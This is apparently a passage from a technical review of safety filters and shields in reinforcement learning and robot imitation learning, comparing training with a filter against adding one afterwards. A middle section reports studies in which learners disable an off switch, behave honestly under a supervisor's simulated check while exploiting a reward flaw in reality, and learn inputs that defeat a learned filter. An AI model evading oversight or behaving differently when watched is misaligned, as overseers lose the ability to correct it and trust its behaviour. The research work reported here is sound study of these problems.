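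Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Turning Safety into Competence* that the guarantee for a single agent does not carry over directly to competitive games, where a player's safety and success depend on an opponent who can also change. They prove a version for two players with perfect filters. If neither player can gain by changing policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The result does not cover an opponent willing to act unsafely. They also keep the same filter in training and deployment.

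The theorem does not cover a policy that copies fixed demonstrations, because such a policy never acts during training. If the demonstrators worked without the filter, the recordings contain no interventions, and rerunning the training with the filter switched on changes nothing. New demonstrations recorded through the filter would include the detours and stops it causes. But the policy would still only be imitating, and the bounds on compounding error would still apply.

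### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. They ran each method with five random seeds.

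The experiments used two filters during training. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state in that time. Stopping counts as safe here because the pillars and walls, unlike people in a corridor, don't move. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with each run ending at a violation. The filtered policies were also trained with SAC.

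The rollout filter had no violations on either task with any seed. The value filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. After the same number of training steps, CPO had the most violations on Goal and plain SAC had the most on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same final return. CPO's return was far lower at the end of the planned training and caught up only when Oh and colleagues ran it for longer. On Circle, the policy trained through the rollout filter learned faster and reached a higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that without a filter, a car trying to go fast near a wall wastes many attempts on crashes. The results support the claim that a filter need not impair learning. They do not show how much worse a policy does when the filter is added only after training, because the experiment did not include a policy trained without a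 filter and then run with one.

### The policy as learned and the behaviour as executed

The theorem treats the policy's proposal as its action. Many learning programs instead record the executed action, which can change what the policy learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this case with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. They add a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi,s)$ to an ordinary model of states, actions and rewards. The rule gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. They call the learned policy $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. Because the rule can depend on the whole of $\pi$, it also covers a supervisor who checks how the policy would behave in other states before letting it act. The model assumes that policies depend only on the current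 state, so it must be extended to cover policies with memory.

Suppose now that, in the junction example, only the filter's sensor can detect people, and the learner records executed actions. *Q-learning* keeps a table of the value of each action in each state, and values the next state by its best action. In the short corridor, "forward" gets a value of 10 because the learner records it only on trips when the filter allows it. The learner records the other trips as "turn back", which is worth 0. Q-learning therefore values the short corridor at 10, prefers it to the long one and earns 1 point on average. Although it trained through the filter, it learns the same route as a policy trained without the filter.

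*Sarsa*, a related algorithm, values the next state by a particular next action instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose, which is "forward", and makes the same mistake as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed, so it values the short corridor at 1 and takes the long one. It accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores those at the current step. *Evolution strategies* test whole policies instead of keeping a table of values, and favour the policies that earn the most, so they account for every modification that affects the total reward.

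Langlois and Everitt tested all four on small simulated tasks. In one, a supervisor might freeze the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gave a small reward, but drinking it made many later actions random.

| Algorithm | Basis for valuing what comes next | Route in the junction example | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
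| Q-learning | The best available action | Short | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the policy would choose | Short | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | Long | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of the whole policy | Long | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored both kinds of modification. Langlois and Everitt add that developers can choose whether an algorithm accounts for a modification. If the program records the proposed action instead of the executed one, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn to avoid the whisky. Oh and colleagues use this arrangement. It works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state and not on its behaviour in other states.

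A policy trained through a filter can also learn to get around it. In a third task, the agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and could do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, honest work earned a reward of 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. Before allowing real work, a supervisor ran the policy in the simulation and, if it exploited the flaw there, aborted the run with a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit it in both places and were stopped. Langlois and Everitt consider these two algorithms arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

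Unlike a perfect filter, a learned one may have gaps that an agent can exploit. Langlois and Everitt cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind a learned filter came to produce inputs that defeated it. This is a drawback of training through an imperfect filter, since a policy trained without the filter has had no chance to find its gaps.

Developers sometimes want a policy to ignore interventions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the person never meant to discourage it from going out. Orseau and Armstrong define a learner as *safely interruptible*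 if, after many interruptions, it still comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats interruptions as temporary changes to the robot's own behaviour, not as part of its task. It proves that, under standard conditions on learning, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, though a simple change makes Sarsa so. The robot must also sometimes escape interruption during training, because otherwise it never learns what would have happened without the interruption. This goal suits an operator who steps in only during training. If a filter will stay on at deployment, ignoring it during training leads the robot to choose the short corridor.

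### When many proposals lead to the same action

Even if the learner records its proposals, it may get too little information to improve them. One metre from a person, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second to 0.5, so all three earn the same reward. If the best speed there is 0.3, because the robot has to turn into a doorway, the reward gives a policy that proposes 1.5 no indication that a slightly lower proposal would be closer to the best speed. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

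Only part of the signal disappears. If the filter limits motion towards the person but leaves sideways motion free, the policy can still learn how far to move sideways. Gros and colleagues make this exact for policies that choose one definite command in each state. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters. The direction in which to change them to improve the expected return $J$ of the filtered policy is

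$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,M(s)\,\nabla_a A(s,a)\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the filtered policy, evaluated at the executed action. The matrix $M(s)$ accounts for the filter. If the safe region has flat sides, $M(s)$ deletes the directions that the filter blocks and leaves the rest unchanged. If the filter blocks every direction, $M(s)$ is zero and that state teaches the policy nothing. An algorithm that leaves out $M(s)$ will generally compute a biased direction for its updates.

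Policies that sample their proposed actions at random need a different correction. The filter maps many proposed actions to the same point on the edge of the safe region, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm should use the probability of the proposed action and the advantage of the executed action.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to include the filter in training. If the filter is part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem, the signal disappears from the *critic*, the learned estimate of how much return each action brings. A perfectly accurate critic is flat across all proposals that lead to the same correction. An inaccurate critic may still slope slightly across them, which can help the policy change. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, the signal disappears in the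 matrix $M(s)$, however accurate the critic is.

This difference showed up in their experiments with deterministic policies. Several training runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge on the harder tasks, while runs with the filter in the environment did not have this problem. For some algorithms that train stochastic policies, the two designs produce identical updates.

This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, and Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. But the optimality result assumes a policy that is already nearly optimal in the filtered environment, and a learning algorithm stuck on a flat stretch may never produce one. If the best safe speed is 0.5, aliasing does no harm as long as the filter stays on, because a proposal of 1.5 then has the ideal result, but aliasing does do harm when the best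 action lies further inside the safe region.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction, in proportion to its squared size:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))-w\,\lVert a-\phi(s,a)\rVert^2,$$

where the developers choose the weight $w$. With $w=1$, proposing 1.5 metres per second costs 1 point, proposing 1.0 costs 0.25 and proposing 0.6 costs 0.01. The policy now has a reason to lower its proposals towards 0.5, and once it tries speeds below that, the ordinary reward can guide it to 0.3. A fixed fine for every correction would discourage unsafe proposals without showing which of two unsafe proposals was closer to being safe.

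With a perfect filter, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the action the filter would have substituted. But a policy that adds random variation to its commands sometimes oversteps the limit, so a penalty can push it further from the limit than safety requires. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the return of such a policy.

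The penalty also makes the policy less dependent on one particular filter. A policy optimal under the penalised reward never triggers a perfect filter, because proposing the corrected action would earn the same reward without the penalty. Developers could then replace the filter with another perfect one, even one that brakes where the old one swerved, without changing the robot's behaviour.

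## Reinforcement learning experiments: the same filter in training or only afterwards

Theory shows that a policy trained through an ideal filter can match the best safe policy, but not how much performance a policy loses if the filter is added only after training. Measuring that loss requires training one policy without the filter and another through it, then running both behind the same filter. Several studies do this, unlike the Safety Gymnasium experiment, and their results vary widely. In one robot game, adding the filter late reduced a policy's wins by nearly a third, while in a version of the computer game Snake it increased them.

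### A drone on a figure-eight

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated quadrotor once around a figure-eight in five seconds. At each of 250 steps, the drone earned up to 1 point depending on how close it was to its target position, so a perfect flight would earn 250. The predictive filter described earlier kept the drone inside a space 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so no safe policy could follow the whole path. If a policy tried to, the filter would intervene at the outer edges.

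The standard policies trained without the filter. For the others, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to the training:

- The filter corrected the policy's actions.
- The policy lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction.
- Every training flight began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting points. In the table, the penalty for the standard policies is a fixed amount deducted for each step that broke a limit. For the other policies, it is the weight on the squared correction.

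| Training | Penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Roughness of commands with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Without the filter | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| Without the filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Without the filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Through the filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Through the filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
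| Through the filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Through the filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With no penalty, adding the filter only after training lowered the return from 222.1 to 200.2. Some of this loss comes from the rule itself, which puts the edges of the path off limits. But the best policy trained through the filter reached 214.1 under the same rule, so better training could have avoided at least 13.9 of the 21.9 points lost. Experiencing the filter's corrections may not account for all 13.9 points, because safe starting states alone improved the return considerably when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the three changes separately.

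Most of the gap also closes without any of the three changes. A standard policy with a violation penalty of 0.1 earned 210.3 behind the filter, which recovers 10.1 of the 13.9 points. The remaining gap of 3.8 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 points across seeds and starting points. The filter never intervened during this policy's training, but the policy had learned to stay within the limits, so the filter probably had less to correct.

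The penalty's weight has to be well chosen, however. With a weight of 1, the standard policies' return behind the filter was slightly lower than with no penalty, and above 1 their training did not converge. But weights from 0.1 to 10 changed the return of the policies trained through the filter by less than 4 points. These policies also broke the limits on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% or more for the standard policies, which matters if the training is on a real machine. However, each training step took about five times as long, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem.

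The differences were larger on a real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each version five times. The maximum return was 375. With the filter active, the standard policy without a penalty earned 263.5, and the best policy trained through the filter earned 316.1. A standard policy trained with a violation penalty of 1 earned 311.7, closing about nine-tenths of the gap between those two. The same penalty had been too large in the first simulated task, so developers can't assume that a penalty that works well for one task will work for another.

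Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter made more difference on the real drone because it was more cautious there. The filter's model predicted the real drone's motion less accurately, so the filter had to allow for larger errors. They report no returns for real flights without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter reduced each policy's return.

### Chattering

The last column of the table measures chattering, or jerky motion at a limit. If $u_k$ is the set of rotor commands at step $k$ and $\delta t$ is the length of a step, the measure is

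$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left\lVert \frac{u_k-u_{k-1}}{\delta t} \right\rVert^2}.$$

It is low when the commands change gently and high when they jump.

Training through the filter reduced this measure from 16.4 to 7.5 for the policy with the best return. Penalties also reduced it, whether or not the policy had trained through the filter. A standard policy with a violation penalty of 1 reached 3.2. On the real drone, that kind of policy flew the most smoothly, at 143.8, compared with 237.3 for the standard policy without a penalty and 199.9 for the policy with the best return. The real and simulated figures are not comparable, because the real drone's commands were target angles instead of rotor thrusts. In the first simulation, however, the smoothest standard policy also had the lowest return when run with the filter.

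Engineers can also reduce chattering by changing the filter. A predictive filter normally keeps only its next command close to what the policy proposes. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made it do this for the next two commands, chattering fell for every version. They used this setting only in the tests, so even the policies trained through the filter were tested with a slightly different one.

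### Shields for a car and a snake

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared shields used throughout training with shields added afterwards. The five tasks included controlling a voltage converter and an oil pump. Overall, the policies trained with the shield did better.

Brorholt and colleagues call the two arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding, but other researchers use these terms differently. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), a pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. Either can be active during training.

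In the cruise-control task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. A policy trained without the shield and shielded only afterwards had a cost of 11,371, and the shield intervened an average of 13.5 times. A policy trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, which is 39% lower.

The late shield had picked at random among the safe actions whenever it intervened. Brorholt and colleagues therefore kept the policy fixed and tried three other ways of picking the replacement:

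| Replacement action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Chosen to reduce later interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Chosen to reduce cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| The safe action that the policy rates highest | 11,493 | 14.6 |

None came close to 6,912. For a policy of this kind, picking the highest-rated safe action has the same effect as removing the unsafe actions before it chooses. The difference between removing and replacing actions therefore doesn't explain the advantage of training with the shield.

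The replacement rule with the most interventions had the lowest cost, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean better performance. The counts also don't show whether early interventions caused later ones. The 39% difference may be larger than it would be for a carefully trained policy. Brorholt and colleagues trained the policy in this comparison with a penalty of 10 per violation, the smallest of the three nonzero values they tried, and the drone results suggest that a better penalty can close much of the gap.

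Adding a shield only after training did no harm in the two-player version of Snake used in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022). The first snake to eat all the apples of its own colour wins, and a snake that crashes into the other loses. Before each crossing, the shield estimates the risk of a collision within the next several steps for each corridor. It blocks any corridor where the risk exceeds 1%. If the risk exceeds 1% in every corridor, it allows the safest one.

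A policy trained without the shield won 870 of 1,000 games on its own and 913 with the shield on. Policies trained with a shield won between 906 and 925 games with it on. The difference was probably small partly because the shield and the reward favoured the same behaviour. A lost game was penalised by 100 points, so the policy trained without the shield had already learned to avoid collisions. The drone policy, by contrast, received more reward for following the path past the limit. A blocked snake also takes another corridor of the map it was trained on, so the intervention probably doesn't lead it anywhere unfamiliar.

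A simpler learner in the same study could observe only the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. It won 54 of 100 games after training without the shield and 96 of 100 after training with it. The shield was apparently on in both tests.

### Robots near opponents and people

Wu and colleagues tested filters added only after training in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to be the first to reach the other's end line. In the attack–defence version, one robot tries to reach a line before time runs out and the other tries to stop it. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

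Wu and colleagues used four methods to train policies without a filter. One ended the training run at a violation, one subtracted a fixed penalty, one adjusted the penalty automatically to keep violations within a budget, and one was Constrained Policy Optimization. They tested each policy alone and then with a learned filter. They trained a fifth policy through that filter, using the same type of network and training schedule. Each percentage is an average over five seeds and 31,200 games, and the arrows show the change when the filter was added.

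| Training method | Attack–defence: games won | Attack–defence: games without a violation | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 |
| Automatically adjusted penalty | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 |
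| Constrained Policy Optimization | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 |
| Through the filter | 77.5 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 90.0 |

The policy in the first row had the largest loss, winning 22 percentage points fewer games in the attack–defence game with the filter, and it was no safer. Constrained Policy Optimization gained from the filter, probably because it had been losing so many games through its own violations. In the symmetric game, the changes in wins were small, with some policies winning more and others fewer.

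Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without the filter never learned to work with it. In some states they kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. Compounding would produce this pattern, but Wu and colleagues give no intervention counts to test whether it did. They note that the attack–defence game involves more close contact, which would give the filter more occasions to intervene.

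Late filtering explains only part of the advantage of the policy trained through the filter. In the symmetric game, the best of the other policies was already 20.5 points behind before the filter was added. Wu and colleagues observed that feints and sudden turns appeared earlier when a policy trained through the filter, and they suggest that the policy could concentrate on winning because the filter prevented most failures. In tests on a real robot against a human opponent, the policy trained through the filter succeeded in 70% of rounds in each role, but those tests included no policy with a late filter.

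Adding a filter only after training reduced the return much less in the humanoid walking task of Zhang, Singh and colleagues. Without a filter, the robot's walking policy had a return of 2,428 and was safe, meaning it stayed out of the protected region, in 80.4% of runs. They then added a control barrier function filter to this finished policy. At one setting, the robot was safe in 99.7% of runs with a return of 2,362, a loss of less than 3%. The policy trained with their own learned filter in place had almost the same return, 2,365, and was safe in 99.95% of runs. The filter added after training could match that safety rate only at stricter settings, where the return was at most 2,182.

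The late filter probably did so little harm because it changed the velocity command given to the walking policy and left the policy's joint commands alone. The policy had trained to follow many different velocity commands, so a corrected command was the kind of input it had trained on.

In a harder task, the robot also received a push at the start. It was safe in 84.5% of runs with the strictest late filter and 85.5% with the policy trained through the learned filter, but its return fell from 115.5 to 80.0 because of the protective falls described earlier. In the runs where every method failed, the robot entered the unsafe region less deeply with the trained policy.

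Zhang, Singh and colleagues also tested their method without training the policy through the filter, using the simulated car in the Circle task. The average return over three seeds fell from 19.20 to 8.96. This is not a clean test of adding a filter only after training, because the filter was still learning from the policy's behaviour and may have become worse as a result. When they trained a new policy through the finished filter, its return was 18.46, so the policy and the filter don't have to learn together. On a much simpler task, moving a point along a line, removing training through the filter lowered the return by only about 4%.

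### Taking the filter away

A policy trained through a filter can come to depend on it. On the simulated drone, the policy that scored 214.1 with the filter scored 31.2 without it. When the penalty is weak, action aliasing lets a policy output commands far beyond the limit with little loss of reward. The drone carries out those commands if the filter is removed.

A stronger penalty removed most of this dependence. At a weight of 10, the policy earned 210.7 with or without the filter, only 3.4 points less than with the best weight. Without the filter, its results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 14, and it still broke the limits in some flights, as did every other version.

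The Snake policies show the same dependence to a lesser degree. Tested without the shield, the policy trained with it won 698 of 1,000 games, and the policy trained without it won 870. When Könighofer and colleagues subtracted 100 points for every action the shield blocked, wins rose from 698 to 776. They suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because a blocked action may come well before the collision it could cause.

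Policies can lose this dependence if they keep learning after the shield is gone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used six grid worlds in which the agent can't observe everything. In one, a rover with a noisy position reading has to reach a far corner without running out of energy. They trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or gradually lowered the probability of applying it, while training continued up to 5,000 episodes in total.

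| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

These are averages over the six worlds. Policies whose shield was removed gradually also earned about as much reward as those that kept it. Könighofer and colleagues, by contrast, tested each Snake policy without further training after removing the shield, so it could not learn from the mistakes the shield had been preventing.

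The tasks differ as well. In the grid worlds, rewards are so rare that a learner without a shield may rarely find one. In one world, random actions without a shield reached the goal about 1% of the time. Carr and colleagues attribute part of the lasting benefit to the rewards that policies found early on while shielded. Their study measures how well policies perform when a shield is removed after training, but not when one is added to a policy trained without it.

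### New surroundings with the filter on

A policy trained with its filter active can still face changes in its surroundings. Cinun and Hu (*SAFTER*, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a field of obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still stop in time after carrying out the proposed command. On the five training maps, the robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it, so this policy depended on its filter far less than the best drone policy did.

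They then tested the robot on three new maps, with the filter on. It succeeded in 98.8% of runs on the map most like the training maps, 88.6% on one with narrower passages and 61.4% on one with tighter gaps and obstacles of new shapes and sizes. Every failed run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The filter's guarantee covers a simplified model of the robot's motion, so these failures can still happen. In 30 trials on each of two real courses, the robot succeeded 73.3% of the time on one and 76.7% on the other.

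A policy trained through a simpler filter, which checks only the robot's current clearance, succeeded in 69.0%, 48.4% and 33.8% of runs on the three simulated maps. An ordinary policy with no filter succeeded in 34.2%, 20.8% and 17.4%. Cinun and Hu report no results for that ordinary policy with their filter added, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having the filter on and how much from training through it.

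Cinun and Hu's study shows that how a policy learns from the filter can matter as much as whether the filter is present. An exact calculation of the policy's updates has to account for the filter, as the matrix $M(s)$ does in the formula of Gros and colleagues. Cinun and Hu trained one policy with the exact calculation and a second with an approximation, which assumes that any small change in the proposed command changes the corrected command by the same amount. They trained and tested both policies with the same filter. On the hardest map, the success rate was 61.4% with the exact calculation and 6.2% with the approximation.

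Removing the reward term that discouraged corrections lowered the success rate from 98.8% to 95.6% on the easiest new map but raised it from 88.6% to 94.4% on the second and from 61.4% to 76.2% on the hardest. A few runs now timed out, but on the hardest map the share ending in a collision, fall or wall contact dropped from 38.6% to 20.6%. Developers who tested only on the easiest new map would have had reason to keep the term.

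## Experiments with robots trained on demonstrations

A robot that learns only by copying demonstrations can't train with a safety filter active, and most demonstrators worked without one. The recordings show how to reach for a can from the usual direction, but not how to continue after something has pushed the arm 20 centimetres to one side. Most experiments with these robots therefore keep the policy fixed and compare filters, though a few change the demonstrations instead.

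Many of these robots use a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements like those the demonstrators made in similar situations. Because the starting numbers are random, the policy can produce different plans from the same view of the scene. Most diffusion policies plan in action chunks. The policy that Römer and colleagues ran on a real arm predicted 16 movements at a time, carried out six of them and then predicted again.

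Vision-language-action models usually have the same gap in their training. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers start from a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations by behaviour cloning.

### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues designed path-consistent filtering, which can slow or stop a robot but never moves it off the path its policy planned. The filter turns each chunk into the fastest motion through the planned points that the robot's joints allow. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks the next short stretch of this motion together with a stop along the same path. It works out everywhere the robot could be during that time and everywhere a nearby person could reach. The robot goes ahead if the two regions don't overlap, and otherwise carries out the last stop that passed the check. The robot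 therefore always has a verified way to stop, and it later resumes from a point on its planned path.

The real robot's policy received no velocities, so that slowing the robot down would not give the policy unfamiliar inputs. In simulation, however, the policy received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps, from which it could have inferred their speeds. Römer and colleagues report no test of a policy that received velocities, so it is unclear how much leaving them out helped.

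The filter has a strict mode and a force-limited mode. In strict mode, the robot must have stopped before any contact with a person could happen. The force-limited mode allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a threshold for pain or injury. For a fork near a person's face, this threshold was 0.001 joules.

The real arm performed three tasks. In sorting, it put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In handover, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In feeding, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face and pulled it out. The policies learned from 50 demonstrations per task, and each result comes from 30 runs. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, performed only the handover.

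| Task and policy | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Share of time in violation without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |

Success rates with and without the filter differed by 0.03, or one run in 30, so the filter had no measurable effect on success. The robot broke the safety rule in every run without the filter and in none with it. Tasks like these need a filter, and the practical question is which one to use.

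On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tested a control barrier function filter, which pushes the arm away from the person. The policy succeeded in 43% of runs with this filter, compared with 80% with path-consistent filtering and 77% with the person present and no filter. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter often pushed the gripper outside the region the demonstrations covered, and that the policy then struggled to get back. When the policy did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

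The person may also have made the task harder before any filter intervened. With nobody at the table and the blocks always in the same starting places, the success rate was 0.93.

In simulation, a ball moving across the table replaced the person. The policies learned the Lift, Can and Square tasks of the robomimic benchmark from 200 demonstrations each, and each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Control and filter | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
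|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper commands, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Joint commands, no filter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Joint commands, barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Joint commands, path-consistent filter, strict | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Joint commands, path-consistent filter, force-limited | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Joint commands, strict, one movement at a time | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

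Römer and colleagues describe their filter as 68% better in simulation and 37% better on the real robot, but these figures are differences in percentage points (0.72 minus 0.04 and 0.80 minus 0.43). The filters compared in simulation also follow different rules, since the force-limited mode may touch the ball and the barrier filter may not. When both filters must avoid contact, the gain is 65 points.

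### Other reasons for the failures

Römer and colleagues attribute the barrier filter's failures to unfamiliar states, but their simulations also show two large losses that don't come from a filter pushing the robot aside.

Changing the control interface alone lowered average success from 0.91 to 0.70. The policy had learned to command gripper movements, but the path-consistent filter needs joint movements. Converting between them probably introduced small errors, which mattered most in the Square task. An engineer who compared the filtered robot with the original would have blamed the filter for a loss of about 20 percentage points that occurs even when the filter never intervenes.

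The version in the last row also brakes along the planned path, but it plans each movement separately instead of using the whole chunk. It averaged 28 points lower than the normal strict version. Römer and colleagues say that applying older filters of this kind to chunks either stops the robot at every planned point or skips some of the points. A filter can therefore do a lot of harm even if it doesn't push the robot off its planned path.

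The barrier filter also used joint commands, so its average success rate of 0.04 should be compared with 0.70. That is still a drop of 66 percentage points, but we can't tell from the success rates how those runs failed. A run counts as a failure whether the arm reaches an unfamiliar position and can't recover or stands still in front of the ball until time runs out.

### Robots that stop in familiar places

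A barrier filter can make a robot stand still even when its controller was not trained, so there is no training distribution to leave. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse controllers that bring a system to its target from any starting point. With the filter added, the system can instead stop at the edge of the safe region, circle forever or drift away without limit.

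The condition for stopping is easiest to follow for a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. Let $k(x)$ be the velocity that the controller commands at position $x$, and let $\nabla h$ be the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, which is straight away from the obstacle. On the edge of the safe region, where $h=0$, the filter permits no motion towards the obstacle. It removes that part of $k(x)$ and keeps the rest. The robot stops at a point $x_*$ if nothing is left:

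$$h(x_*)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad k(x_*)=\delta\,\nabla h(x_*)\ \text{ for some }\ \delta<0.$$

This means the controller is steering straight at the obstacle. The function $\alpha$, which sets how fast the robot may approach, does not appear in the condition, so adjusting it doesn't remove the stopping point.

If the delivery robot always heads straight for its target and a person stands exactly in between, the robot stops half a metre in front of the person. If it approaches slightly to one side, it keeps some sideways motion and gets past, so this stopping point affects very few runs. Other stopping points attract every robot that comes near them. Mestres and colleagues give an example of a non-convex obstacle that creates one of these attracting points for every controller that would otherwise reach the target. They also show that, under their assumptions, a bounded obstacle always creates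 at least one stopping point for systems moving in a plane.

Jun and Joa observed stalls in their parking simulations. They combined four policies, each trained by reinforcement learning to reach a different parking place, into one policy with four candidate manoeuvres. One filter they tested took the candidate with the highest weight and searched for a safe path close to it. When a wall blocked the preferred side of the car park, the car reached a parking place in 0 of 50 runs with this filter. It never collided, and in the run they illustrate, it stopped near the wall. A filter that considered all four candidates together and looked two seconds ahead parked the car in all 50 runs.

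Without the wall, the single-candidate filter failed in all 50 runs when it looked one second ahead and succeeded in all 50 when it looked two seconds ahead. The policies were the same in every case, so the filter's settings decided the result. The car can fail this way even in a familiar situation. A filter that looks only a short way ahead may find no safe path that makes progress, and then standing still is the closest safe option.

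Stalls may therefore explain some of the barrier filter's failures in the experiments of Römer and colleagues. In the sorting task, their plots fit unfamiliar states better than stalls as the cause, and a robot that had merely stopped would be freed when the person's hand moved on, which it soon does. But the plots show a random selection of runs, and the researchers didn't count how many failures began outside the region covered by the demonstrations. A more direct test would be to turn the filter off, start the arm in positions where the filter had left it, and count how often the policy still finished the task.

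### Interventions when the robot cannot stop

In *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024), a policy learned from demonstrations to steer a simulated aircraft down a runway using camera images. A filter took over the steering whenever the aircraft was about to reach a position from which it could no longer stay on the runway. The aircraft moved at a constant 5 metres per second, so the filter couldn't bring it to a halt.

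When the filter had the aircraft's exact position, it kept the aircraft on the runway. But in the run that Ciftci and colleagues illustrate, the policy didn't return to the centre line after regaining control. They explain that the policy had learned little about recovering.

In a test flight, the filter steered a small real quadrotor clear of the first obstacles and handed control back to the policy, which couldn't return to its task. The quadrotor swung across to the other side of the test area, where the filter had to intervene again. Compounding error would produce this pattern, in which one intervention leads to the next. However, Ciftci and colleagues describe it in a single flight and don't report how often it happened.

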